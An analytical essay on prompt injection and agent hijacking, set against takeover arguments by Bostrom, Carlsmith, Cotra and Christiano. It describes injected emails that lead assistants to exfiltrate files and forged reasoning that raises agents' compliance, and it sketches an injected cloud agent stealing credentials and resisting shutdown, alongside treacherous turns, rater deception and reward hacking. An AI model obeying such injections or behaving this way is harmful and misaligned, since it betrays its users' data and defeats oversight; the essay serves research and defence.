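# Prompt injection, agent hijacking and the older models of AI takeover

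## How text in an agent's surroundings can redirect it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, which produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker puts instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them even though the attacker has no right to give it instructions. At first this was mostly a nuisance, as when a translation program printed a joke instead of a translation. It became more serious once developers began to build agents, which run a language model in a loop with tools so that it can search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or buy things. Anyone who can place a sentence in a web page, email or document that the agent will open has some chance of steering what it does next. An agent has been hijacked when the attack works and it pursues the attacker's aim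 instead of its user's.

Security engineers have mostly treated prompt injection as a matter of stolen data and broken software. It also bears on an older debate about whether AI systems could take power from people. That debate has mostly concerned systems with flawed goals, but an attacker can hijack an agent whose goals have no such flaw.

### The agent loop

Bolin (2026), who helps build OpenAI's programming agent Codex, describes its loop in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*. A program around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the user's request and various standing instructions. Software converts the prompt into tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a word or part of one. The model processes these tokens and generates more, which form either a final answer or a request for a tool, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. The model cannot run the command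 itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, possibly for hundreds of tool calls, until the model produces a message for the user and requests no more tools.

What an agent reads stays in its context. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, so a web page read at the third step is still there at the thirtieth, unless the conversation has grown so long that the harness has replaced it with a condensed version.

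The model also receives everything as a single sequence of tokens, including the developer's instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the user's request, its own earlier output and the contents of every file and web page it reads. Developers add markers to show which role each stretch of text belongs to, and OpenAI ranks the system role first, followed by developer, user and assistant. Agents also need a label for the output of tools, which *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes as outside content that the model should take in but never obey. But the markers are also tokens, and no separate mechanism enforces them, so whether they have the intended effect depends on what the model learned in training.

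### An email assistant asked for a summary

In 2023 the developer Justin Alvey showed a prototype assistant that took spoken requests, searched his email and sent replies. Simon Willison, the programmer who named prompt injection, asked in *Prompt injection* (2023) what the assistant would do if a stranger emailed it instructions.

A user asks such an assistant to summarise the morning's mail. The harness combines the developer's instructions, a list of tools (search the mailbox, open an attachment, send a message) and the user's request into a prompt. The model outputs a call to the search tool, and the harness fetches ten new messages and appends them to the prompt. Nine are ordinary. The tenth is from a stranger and contains a request addressed to the assistant, worded much as the user might word it, to forward certain files to an outside address.

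The harness now sends the whole sequence back to the model, which should respond with a summary and perhaps a warning about the tenth message. In a hijacking, the model instead outputs a call to find the files and, on the next round, a call to send them. The harness carries out both calls. The mail server accepts the outgoing message because it comes from the user's account with the user's credentials. The model then writes the summary, and the user sees no sign that anything else happened.

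Most of the system worked as intended. The assistant had to open unsolicited mail, including the stranger's, to summarise it. The harness ran a well-formed request, and the server checked a valid login. The failure occurred when the model chose its next action based on text from every source and gave the stranger's sentence the same authority as the user's. No later component has a record of whose words led to the request, so none can block it on that ground.

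Willison's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* reports that the AI feature of Superhuman, a commercial email program, followed an injection in one message when asked to summarize recent mail. It submitted the content of dozens of other messages, some of them financial, legal and medical, to the attacker's online form. The data left through a rule that let the program load images from a Google address that could also store information, so the leak depended on this channel as well as on the model following the injection. The company issued a fix. Elsewhere, Willison calls the combination that allows this kind of theft the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a means of communicating with the outside. An email assistant has all three by design. The trifecta only covers theft, though, and an agent able to delete records could do damage without an outgoing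 channel.

### Why the model confuses its sources

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model predicts the next token from the sequence so far and has no internal categories for "instruction" and "data".

This description of the architecture is right, but it does not explain why a model obeys one injected passage and ignores another. Developers train models to give more weight to text under some labels than under others. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that this training lowers the risk without removing it. The next question is what the models have learned from it.

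Ye and colleagues investigated why a model resists an injection. It might resist because it processes the passage as tool output rather than as an instruction. Or it might resist because the passage resembles attacks in its training data, which doesn't help against a new kind of attack. The model's outputs look the same in either case, so the researchers examined its internal states.

At each layer of its computation a model represents every token as a long list of numbers, and researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a property off that list. The obvious way to build a probe for roles would be to train it on ordinary conversations. The trouble is that text with a user label also sounds like a user, so the probe might learn the style and not the label. The authors instead took passages of plain web text and placed each identical passage under five different labels: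 system, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output. With the words held constant, the probe could learn only the trace that the label leaves. For a token t with internal state h_t, it then gives a probability for each role, and the authors define

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

with a matching score for every other role.

Next they relabelled the users' messages in 200 real conversations as tool output. Userness stayed between 76% and 88% in the four models they tested, though it should have dropped to about zero if labels governed how a model represents text. The score for tool output never passed 20%. A small demonstration on one model gave a similar result. In a conversation about gardening, the passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation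 was labelled as user text.

In what the researchers call role confusion, text that sounds like it comes from a particular role gains that role's authority. Style is the strongest cue they found, but a bare statement in the text about who is speaking also shifts the Userness score, and they used such statements to test agents. They wrote 212 framings around a request to upload a private file, keeping the wording of the request fixed, then hid them in randomly chosen web pages and asked an agent to summarise the pages. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time in the group where the request scored lowest on Userness and 70% of the time in the group where it scored highest. The probe measures this score before the agent starts generating its reply.

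In another set of experiments, the injected text imitated the model's own reasoning. Plain injections had succeeded in 0 to 2% of attempts, except against one small model, where they succeeded in 26%. When the web page also contained imitation reasoning in favour of uploading the file, the agents uploaded it in 56 to 70% of attempts. In a chat version of the test, which used harmful requests instead of web pages, the quality of the reasoning hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked in 60% of cases and plausible ones in 63%. But success fell from 61% to 10% when a second model reworded the forged passages to remove the characteristic style while keeping the argument.

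That rewording test is the best evidence in the paper, because it comes close to changing one thing at a time. The agent result is a little weaker, because a framing that names the user as the speaker could raise compliance through something other than the internal signal that the probe detects. The paper reports that Userness still predicts success among framings that all make the same claim about the speaker, which strengthens the result, though it remains a correlation. The paper also probes only models with 20 to 120 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) and leaves larger ones to future work.

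*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that agents would remain open to attack even if role confusion were cured entirely. Suppose, with the email assistant again, that the tenth message makes no request but falsely says that the user's accountant has a new address, on a day when the user wants the accounts sent off. A model that attributed every sentence to the right person could still send them to the thief. The paper draws on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that judges a flow of information by whether it fits the norms of its setting. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that an attacker can misdescribe the flow, tamper with the norms or mix several flows together. For any flow that a defender blocks, the attacker can construct a context in which it looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the norms ends up blocking flows that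 the user wanted.

This argument concerns what is always possible, not how much work the attacker must do. It does separate two failures that people tend to lump together as "injection". The first is mistaking a stranger's sentence for the user's, a weakness peculiar to language models that better training or a different architecture might one day fix. The second is believing a false address, which human secretaries also do.

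### SQL injection and the confused deputy

The name "prompt injection" comes by analogy from SQL injection, an attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. A careless website builds its query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a malicious visitor can type something that the database executes as part of the command. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, and the database treats that input as a value even if it looks like a command. According to David C, these attacks peaked around 2010 and are now rare on websites.

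In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) hoped for something similar, a model that would accept instructions through one input and data through another. A variant of OpenAI's GPT-3 already had separate fields for the two, but attackers could still inject instructions through the data field. In an April 2023 update, he judged the idea extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the then-current architecture, because the model receives the contents of all fields as one sequence, however many fields a developer offers. In *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) had already admitted that he knew how to prevent SQL injection but had "no idea" how to prevent prompt injection reliably.

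David C thinks comparing prompt injection to SQL injection does harm because it leads engineers to expect a cure. He prefers an older comparison, the confused deputy. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its staff had installed a compiler, a program that translates other programs into machine code, and had given it permission to write in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Customers could also name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

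The compiler had the right to write to that file, but the customer did not. Hardy attributes the fault to the compiler drawing authority from both its owner and its user without being able to keep the two apart. His remedy was the capability, a single object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The compiler would then have used the customer's capability to write the customer's output, and that output could not have overwritten the billing file.

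Hardy also says that the compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong on the day the staff added the extra permission. The email assistant becomes unsafe in the same way. If it can only print a summary, an injection produces a bad summary, but once it has a tool for sending mail, the same injection results in a theft, although nobody has altered the model. The harm depends on the agent's permissions, meaning everything it is technically able to do with the accounts, files, tools and money within its reach. Even the developer can find these hard to keep track of. Codex, for instance, confines its own command-line tool to a restricted area, but Bolin notes that tools from outside suppliers have to enforce their own limits.

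Engineers could repair Hardy's compiler, but David C doubts that anyone can do the same for a language model, which he calls "inherently confusable". He advises designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools.

### Jailbreaks and misuse

People often use "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking, in which a user gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Willison (2024) complained about this usage. His definitions, which maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, distinguish the two by how the prompt is put together. A jailbreak targets the safety filters inside the model, while an injection requires an application that joins trusted text to untrusted text.

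In practice, jailbreaking and hijacking differ in who gets hurt and what the model does. A jailbreaker is the user, and wants something like instructions for a weapon. That request is objectionable whoever makes it, so a developer can train the model to refuse it. In a hijacking, the user is usually the victim, and the action is often innocent in itself. Forwarding files, for example, is exactly what an email assistant should do when its user asks. Ye and colleagues point out that a model that has learned to be wary of uploads in general will also balk at its own user's uploads.

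Misuse is harm that the person operating the system intends, with or without a jailbreak, such as when a fraudster uses a model to write scam letters. In a hijacking, the operator does not intend the harm, and vetting customers or banning bad ones does not stop an attacker who never opened an account.

The line between jailbreaks and prompt injection is not always clear. Some jailbreaks disguise the user's message as text from a more privileged role, and Ye and colleagues count those as prompt injection because the same confusion about roles explains both.

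### Where the idea came from

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3 was told to translate a text but obeyed a command inside the text instead. Simon Willison proposed the name "prompt injection" the next day. Within the week, a recruitment startup had released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers had gotten it to threaten to overthrow the president.

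In all these cases, the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term indirect prompt injection for attacks through content that the model retrieves. An attacker could put text on a web page for a search to find, send it by email, or plant it in code that other programmers import. The paper demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and the researchers' own GPT-4 applications. Hidden text on a web page led Bing Chat to persuade the user to reveal his name and to offer a link that would send it to the attacker. The researchers compared reading untrusted text to running untrusted code. They also noted that an attacker might not need to specify each step, because the model would often work out the steps from a stated goal, whereas Hardy's compiler could only use the file name it was given.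 They listed dangers including data theft, fraud and email assistants that spread an injection to other people's assistants like a computer worm.

Agents of the kind they anticipated are now in ordinary use. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the change as a move from harmful output to harmful action. A system that once produced a misleading paragraph may now open files, retrieve passwords, run code or move money before a human reviewer steps in. The cases so far have involved correspondence, names and private files. It is still an open question whether the same failure could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, the collapse of critical systems or a lasting loss of human control.

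## What the older takeover models assume, and who warned about hostile input

Researchers were arguing about AI catastrophe long before language models had access to email. The accounts they discuss most concern takeover, in which AI systems gain power over humanity that people can no longer take back. These accounts explain takeover through misalignment, meaning that a system has or acts on aims that its developers and users did not intend. The four most relevant here differ considerably in how many systems take part and how quickly things go wrong. To compare them with hijacking, it helps to know where the harmful aim comes from in each, whose aim it is and how long it lasts.

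### Four accounts of takeover

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a machine that far exceeds human performance in virtually every field of interest. He worries most that one such machine could gain a large enough lead to impose its will on everyone else. He holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a highly intelligent machine need not have a good one. In his scenario, the builders give the machine the wrong goal through programming or training. It may then behave well while it is weak and act against them once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

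In the older takeover models, the AI has a goal of its own and a reason to keep it. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives Bostrom's list of things that would help an agent with nearly any aim: staying in existence, keeping its goals unchanged, becoming more capable, developing technology and gathering resources. The claim that agents with very different aims would all have reason to seek such things is called instrumental convergence. It implies that an AI could seek power even if nobody designed it to. Carlsmith illustrates this with an OpenAI experiment that trained two teams of programs to play hide and seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight, but they learned to take the ramps and lock them away before the seekers could use them.

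Carlsmith, who wrote his report at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues that many competing AI systems could leave humans as powerless as a single dominant one could. The systems he has in mind outperform the best humans at some task that brings real power, such as hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining or losing power would affect those plans. He compares humans in this scenario to chimpanzees, which are at our mercy even though no single person rules them.

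Carlsmith traces the harmful aim to two weaknesses in how people train AI. Developers reward a measurable proxy for what they want, and a strong enough system finds ways to score well on the proxy without doing what they want. One program, rewarded for hitting green blocks along a boat-race course, drove in circles hitting the same blocks. Training also selects systems by their behaviour, which doesn't determine what they pursue, so a program that has only seen mazes with a green arrow at the exit may learn to look for green arrows rather than exits. The resulting aim need not be long-term, but he considers long-term aims the most dangerous because they give a system time to gather power and a reason to behave well until its developers release it.

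Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay describes training in more detail. A company trains a model on a wide range of research and computer work and rewards it according to human ratings. The raters make mistakes, so work that exploits those mistakes sometimes scores better than honest work, and training favours a model that understands what earns reward and deceives its raters when that earns more. Carlsmith cites a small example of this, a system that learned from human feedback to move its hand so that it only looked as if it were grasping an object. In Cotra's story the company then runs many copies of the model on research that no human can follow. At that point seizing control becomes a better way for the model to get whatever it is after than behaving well. The developers mean well throughout, but their training method produces the model's aim, and every copy shares it.

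Paul Christiano's 2019 essay "What failure looks like" describes two ways people could lose control to many AI systems rather than one. In the first, institutions hand more and more decisions to systems that pursue what people can measure, and society gradually loses the ability to steer towards anything else. In the second, training produces systems that seek influence, because seeking influence is a good way to score well. Other systems are supposed to catch them, but Christiano expects this to fail once the influence-seeking systems can outthink the ones monitoring them. Many systems with no common plan could then cause a collapse from which people can't recover, perhaps during a war or after a serious cyberattack. Outsiders matter in this account only as a source of disorder. Critics sometimes describe the whole older literature as being about "a single misaligned optimizer", which is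 accurate for much of Bostrom's work but not for most of Christiano's essay.

In all four accounts, the systems' aim results from how people build and train them, and it persists from one task to the next. A hijacked agent gets its aim after deployment, from a piece of text, and the aim serves whoever wrote that text. The aim lasts until the text leaves the agent's context, unless the agent has copied the text into a file or memory that it will read again.

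### A hijacked agent in Carlsmith's argument

Carlsmith's account is the easiest to test against hijacking because he divides it into six premises and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. Multiplying these probabilities gave him about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, which he raised to more than 10% in May 2022. An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of any future humanity could realistically have.

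Suppose an agent manages a company's computing accounts. It has no ambitions of its own and does what its users ask on every ordinary input. When it opens a web page that contains an injection, it starts trying to gain control of those accounts for the page's author.

| Carlsmith's premise | His 2021 probability | The hijacked agent |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, developers will be able to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems at a feasible cost | 65% | Applies to takeover; lesser harm needs only an agent with enough permissions |
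| They will have strong incentives to do so | 80% | Applies |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Bypassed, if the difficulty lies in giving systems the right goals |
| Some deployed systems will meet inputs on which they seek power, because of problems with their objectives, and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | The part about inputs applies; the cause is open to dispute |
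| This will grow until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | Fails, unless something keeps the aim going |
| That loss will be an existential catastrophe | 95% | Applies, if AI systems end up in control |

Carlsmith expects people to build these systems mainly because they are useful, and the same incentive applies to agents that can be hijacked. An agent becomes more useful as it gains more mail to read and more accounts to act through, but this access also exposes it to input from strangers.

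Most of the report's technical argument concerns the premise about the difficulty of building safe systems. Carlsmith argues that an unsafe system can look attractive to deploy if it hides its aims until it has passed its tests. An agent that is later hijacked has nothing to hide. It passes because it behaves well on every input the testers try, and an attacker then writes one they did not think of. Carlsmith divides the practical problem into making a system safe on some set of inputs and keeping its inputs within that set. A developer who lets an agent browse the open web gives up much of the control that the second task requires, however well the training went.

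An injected aim could give an agent reasons to seek power, because instrumental convergence doesn't depend on where an objective came from. If a stranger told a sufficiently capable agent to secure something large and lasting, the agent would have the same reasons to acquire money, access and protection from shutdown as if it had picked up the objective in training. But the injections described so far set small tasks, such as sending a file, which an agent can finish in minutes, and Carlsmith notes that short-term aims give weaker reasons to seek power. The hijacked agent also keeps the rest of its training, so if its developers taught it to refuse open grabs for power, the attacker has to get around that refusal, as a jailbreaker would.

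The argument fails at the step from large damage to permanent loss of control. Carlsmith thinks humans might well stop systems that seek power, but he fears they will fail because such systems would work against them by lying about their goals, copying themselves to other machines or waiting for a better moment. He compares this with nuclear contamination, which is hard to clean up but doesn't resist the cleanup. Harm from a system that does not seek power is easier to limit, because the system won't try to gain more power or fight to keep what it has.

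A hijacked agent falls somewhere between the two. It may resist as long as the injected task gives it a reason to, but closing the session normally removes the task. The attacker can still plant the text again, and the text can also persist if it makes each agent pass it on.

Carlsmith's estimate would not cover a case in which a human attacker gained power, because a footnote excludes scenarios in which AI systems "empower human actors in the wrong ways". Such an outcome might be just as bad for everyone else, but his argument counts only cases in which AI systems end up with power. That could happen if the attacker was itself a misaligned AI, or if a human attacker started something they could not stop.

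### Whether his definition of alignment already covers it

A defender of the older models could answer that hijacking is itself misalignment, since Carlsmith defines alignment by how a system behaves across inputs. He calls a system fully aligned if it shows no misaligned behaviour on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of our universe, and practically aligned if it shows none on the inputs it will actually receive. By inputs he means information that reaches the system through the channels its designers intended. He excludes direct tampering with the system's internals, because a soldier can be loyal even if brain surgery could make him disloyal.

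That wording covers hostile text, since designers intend a browsing agent to read web pages, and a page could plainly contain an injection. But Carlsmith reserves the word "misaligned" for unintended behaviour that arises from problems with a system's objectives. He adds in a footnote that there will always be possible inputs that deceive a system or lead it to act catastrophically, and that this alone does not make it misaligned. In the kind of attack Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe, an email gives a false address for the user's accountant, and the deceived assistant sends the accounts to a thief while remaining aligned in Carlsmith's sense.

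The more typical injection, in which the agent mistakes a stranger's words for its user's, is harder to classify. We can describe the agent as trying to do what its user wants but being wrong about who is speaking. This resembles Carlsmith's example of a failure that is not misalignment, in which a system tries to make money on the stock market but loses it because of a false belief about a price. Christiano's notion of intent alignment, which Carlsmith discusses, supports the same conclusion. An agent is intent-aligned if it tries to do what a person wants, acting on something like a hypothesis about what that is, and here the hypothesis is false.

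But one can equally describe the agent as having learned to follow whatever reads like an instruction. In training, that nearly always coincided with what the user wanted, just as the green arrow coincided with the exit. The attacker's web page contains an instruction the user doesn't want followed, like a maze where the arrow is away from the exit. On this description, the agent had the wrong objective and so was misaligned before the attacker found it.

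The experiments of Ye and colleagues on role confusion slightly favour the first description, since internal signs that a model represents a passage as coming from the user predict whether it will obey. They can't settle the matter, because a model that follows instructions in general might show the same signs. Carlsmith admits that he has no rigorous way to separate bad objectives from other causes of unintended behaviour. If necessary, he says, one could drop the word "alignment" and speak of catastrophic behaviour whatever its source. That would include hijacking, but it would weaken his argument, which relies on the system's own objectives to explain why it would keep resisting after people tried to stop it.

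Even if the definition allows for hostile input, Carlsmith does not discuss it when he explains why a deployed system will meet inputs unlike those in its training. He mentions that the world changes and that a system may recognise that it now has real influence, but not that somebody might choose the inputs to cause a failure. He names computer security as perhaps the closest existing analogue to the problem of a system that deceives its testers, but in that comparison the adversary is the AI.

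### Warnings about hostile input

In 2016, years before his essay on takeover, Christiano argued that the problems of controlling AI and securing it were basically the same. He expected the technical difficulties to appear first in a security context, and he thought researchers should describe them as security problems because that sounded less exotic. A critic objected that security has no counterpart to the problem of working out human values in detail. Christiano answered that if a gap between an AI's values and people's caused trouble, it would most likely be in a situation that an adversary had crafted.

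Wei Dai, a longtime participant in these debates, replied that he really hoped AI control would not require robustness to adversarial inputs. He knew of only two ways to secure a computer system, proving it secure or finding its weaknesses before an attacker did. Christiano wanted protection against any attacker no smarter than the best AI that people could build with the computers available. Dai saw no way to state that condition formally enough for a proof. He also argued that defenders could not expect to find every weakness that a slightly smarter attacker would.

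Christiano hoped to reduce the risk with red teams, which search for inputs that make a model fail so that developers can train it on them. He expected this to make such inputs very hard to find, but not to eliminate them. Training has since lowered the risk of prompt injection without removing it, which is roughly what both men would have predicted. It is still unclear how hard such inputs must be to find for a model to be safe enough.

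Another critic pointed out that the comparison has a limit, because an AI might fail only when it sees a certain password, and an outsider who doesn't know the password could never trigger the failure. Defending against strangers would then give no protection against the AI itself. Nobody in the exchange mentioned the reverse, that an AI with no hidden trigger of its own can still be vulnerable to strangers.

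Machine-learning systems often behave badly on inputs unlike those they trained on, and in 2018 Dai saw no reason to think that human values were different. An AI faithfully aligned with the person instructing it might therefore accidentally corrupt that person's values by leading them into situations where their judgement no longer works. Other people's AIs might do it on purpose. Dai thought deliberate manipulation would most affect people who were unsure of their moral views. They still hope to learn, so they can't tell their AIs to block every message that might change their minds, as someone who is certain could.

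This attack manipulates the person the AI obeys, not the AI itself. As with hijacking, good alignment does not help, because the AI still serves its user faithfully while someone else decides what the user wants. Christiano agreed that people behave badly on some inputs, but he prioritized building AI that tries to do what people want. Another participant grouped deliberate manipulation with arms races as something harmful that competing AI systems could do even if each was aligned.

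*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a 2019 essay by Ben Pace, uses language closer to that of hijacking. Pace argues that in an environment with optimisers far more powerful than its builders, a system that is merely useful will by default be "taken over by other forces". As he understands it, something like this happened to Google when most changes to its search engine became defences against people gaming its rankings. He also doubts that seeing a little more of what a system does makes it much more secure, just as watching the prison inmates who work in one office block may only lead them to dig their tunnel from the next.

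Yet the forces that most concern Pace arise inside the system. He imagines a slightly faulty bridge that searches for its own weak points, conceals them and waits until it can bring itself down all at once. A commenter replied that it would be better to avoid creating a powerful adversary. Designers would then need very low failure rates, but they wouldn't have to withstand a strong opponent. This is a reasonable answer to the danger Pace described, but it doesn't address prompt injection, where the opponent is an ordinary person with a web page who existed before anyone built the agent.

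*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by Adam Gleave and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gave the fullest warning. It begins with evidence that skill does not make a system robust. KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go better than any human, lost 97% of its games to an opponent that the researchers had trained specifically to exploit it. Training that opponent took less than 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The same kind of attack still won 76% of the time when KataGo searched ten million positions, thousands of times more than it needs to beat the best humans. Go should have been a hard case for the attackers, since Go programs are built to withstand an opponent. The researchers concede that the results may not carry over to other settings, but they also cite work in which language models remained exploitable after considerable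 training against attacks.

They mostly discuss helper systems, such as a model that scores another model's output during training. If the main system can fool its helper, the attempt to align it fails, so here too the attacker is the AI. Gleave and colleagues worried less about outsiders. They thought that an aligned but exploitable main system "would not necessarily pose a danger", especially if it could improve itself enough to repair the weakness. To protect systems still in development, they suggested cutting them off from the network or restricting who could use them, but neither measure is much use for an agent that has to read email from strangers.

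They did, however, consider what would happen if nobody ever solved the problem. They gave this a probability of 35%, against 20% for a solution before transformative AI (AI that remakes the economy) and 45% for one afterwards. In that case, hostile states or misaligned AIs already at large could trick even a highly capable AI that cares about people's interests into acting against those interests. The researchers expected the owners of such systems to fall back on threats of retaliation, as nuclear powers do. They considered this unstable, because the victim of a cyberattack often can't tell who did it and because almost anyone can launch one. The other outcomes they discussed were a pact among AI systems not to attack one another and a single system far enough ahead to defend itself.

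This amounts to hijacking on a very large scale, though Gleave and colleagues don't call it that. It still isn't a model of takeover, because they focus on destructive conflict among exploitable systems and don't explain how an attacker's control of someone else's AI would become permanent. They would even consider the problem solved if attackers could divert most of an AI's resources for a time, provided that the effects didn't last and the attackers eventually ran out of exploits.

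### In what sense hijacking was absent

In a broader survey from the same year, Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside sorted catastrophic AI risks into malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. Hijacking fits best under malicious use, because somebody intends the harm, but it doesn't fit neatly. That category mainly brings to mind people who build, obtain or release a dangerous AI themselves, while a hijacker takes control of an agent whose operator means no harm.

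To its operator, a hijacked agent looks more like a rogue AI, since it has stopped doing what the operator wants. But the explanations given for rogue AI, such as goals that drift or systems that game their targets, again concern the AI's own aims. Carelessness within an organisation, or a race to release agents early, would make hijacking more likely but is not itself hijacking. Hijacking can therefore be placed within the four categories, although none of them describes it.

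Safety researchers did discuss hostile input in the older debate, so the charge that hijacking was absent from it is false in one of its two senses. Christiano and Dai were arguing about hostile input in 2016, and by 2023 Gleave and his colleagues thought it more likely than not that AI systems would transform the economy while attackers could still exploit them.

The narrower claim, that no model of takeover let an outsider set a deployed agent's goal, is right for the accounts of Bostrom, Carlsmith, Cotra and Christiano. Carlsmith's definitions allow for such a case, but he never works through one, and his estimate excludes cases where a human attacker ends up with the power. Gleave and colleagues came closest to an exception. They described an outsider turning a well-meaning AI against the people it serves, but did not develop this into a route to permanent control.

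That omission may not be a mistake. Carlsmith concentrated on systems that seek power because he found it hard to see why people would fail to notice and contain anything else before it became an existential threat. Anyone who regards hijacking as a separate route to catastrophe has to explain why people would fail to contain hijacked systems.

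## The case that hijacking is a separate route to catastrophe

The argument that hijacking is a route of its own starts from agents that work as intended until they read the wrong page. Security researchers have argued for most of its parts separately, though none of the works discussed below puts them all together. Joined up, they give five premises:

1. Agents read content that strangers can write.
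2. Some of that content can redirect them.
3. Agents hold wide permissions.
4. Many agents run on the same few models, so text that redirects one may redirect others.
5. A redirected agent plans towards its new aim with its full ability.

If all five hold, severe harm requires neither a misaligned system nor a malicious operator. An outsider with a harmful aim and somewhere to publish it would be enough. (This assumes that an agent fooled about who is speaking does not count as misaligned, which Carlsmith's definitions leave open.)

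The first premise is easy to accept, since an agent has to read text from strangers to answer email or search the web. *AI Agent Traps*, a Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, adds that the agent may not see the same page its user would. A website can recognise an automated visitor and serve it a version containing instructions that human visitors never see.

The second premise is also safe, because it requires only that some redirecting text exists, and an attacker can try many versions. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) breaks injections down into interchangeable parts and points out that two attacks can have the same structure without sharing a word, so a filter that looks for phrases from the first will miss the second. For a catastrophe, the text would also have to work on agents that matter and keep working until the damage was done.

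How much the third premise supports the argument depends on how the agent is deployed. An agent confined to one mailbox can harm its user, but it can't shut down a power grid. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of AI agents already trade assets worth millions and recommend actions to military commanders, and they expect agents to help run energy and transport networks. The argument requires agents that have such permissions and also read text from outside sources. Operators of critical systems have good reason not to give one agent both, but people don't always follow basic security practices.

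A shared model is not enough to establish the fourth premise. It makes failures more likely to coincide, but it doesn't make the same injection work everywhere. Two companies using the same model give it different instructions, tools and permissions, so an injection that names a tool in one company's system may do nothing in the other's.

The fifth premise is the weakest, because getting an agent to take one action is much easier than getting it to adopt a project. Franklin and colleagues cite WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, in which simple injections partly diverted agents in up to 86% of scenarios but achieved the attacker's goal much less often. An agent can start following injected instructions and then get stuck or return to its user's task.

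In September 2026 Willison quoted OpenAI's account of a case that involved no attacker. During a training run connected with its model GPT-6 Astra, condensing a long conversation left invented instructions in the model's context, including a persona that would assert nature's "primacy over the artificial constructs of human civilization". The model resumed its task, and OpenAI saw no difference in its behaviour. The event was very rare and the run did not produce the released model, so it proves little, but it illustrates that a model does not always adopt an aim described in its context.

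### Power-seeking for an injected goal

The fifth premise also connects the argument to the older theory of takeover. If power helps with almost any goal, it should also help with a goal that the system has just read on a web page.

Suppose an injection tells an agent that manages a company's cloud accounts to keep a certain website online permanently. A capable planner would see that the site needs servers, that servers cost money, and that the company will close the accounts as soon as it notices. Copies elsewhere and credentials that the company can't revoke would help keep the site online. The agent would therefore have reasons to steal, hide and resist shutdown, even though the injected text doesn't mention power.

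An injected aim seldom lasts, but a defender of the argument can reply that it doesn't need to. An agent that received a completely different objective in every session would still work out in most sessions that resources and access help, so the power-seeking would recur.

That is still not the same as a single lasting aim. Each session would start with nothing unless the previous one had left money or credentials behind, and what an agent gathered for one attacker would be of little use to an agent serving another.

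Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* describes the older idea as roughly that many kinds of agent will find power useful for their goals and "hence" will pursue it. That inference can fail, because gaining power takes time and risks discovery, so power can be useful for a goal and still not be worth pursuing. The argument needs an agent that has an ambitious goal, the ability to gain power and a realistic chance to do so.

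Even then, if a model seeks power for almost any goal it is given in text, it will do so for its own user's goals too, and the danger exists without an attacker. If developers have trained that tendency out, the attacker also needs a jailbreak. Hijacking does, however, change who picks the goal. Honest users seldom ask for anything permanent and open-ended, and they would usually accept limits on how the agent pursues their goals. An attacker can pick the goal most likely to lead to trouble and leave out the limits.

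### The seven stages of promptware

Most documented injections have had much smaller aims. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) argues that injections have nonetheless grown into a kind of malware, which it calls promptware. Security teams use a kill chain to divide an attack into steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to stop it. The paper proposes seven steps and applies them to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026, mainly demonstrations by researchers. The counts below come from its table of incidents, which differs slightly from its prose in places.

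In the first stage, initial access, the attacker gets text into the model's context. Ordinary malware usually needs a flaw in a program or a victim who runs a file. Promptware can be a sentence, a picture or a sound recording, and one poisoned page can reach every user whose agent retrieves it. All 36 incidents include this stage.

Privilege escalation normally means moving from a limited account to an administrator's. A model has no such accounts, so Brodt and colleagues use the term for jailbreaking. The attacker can skip this stage if the agent would follow the text's instructions anyway. The table still lists it in 33 incidents, partly because the stage includes simple commands to override earlier instructions.

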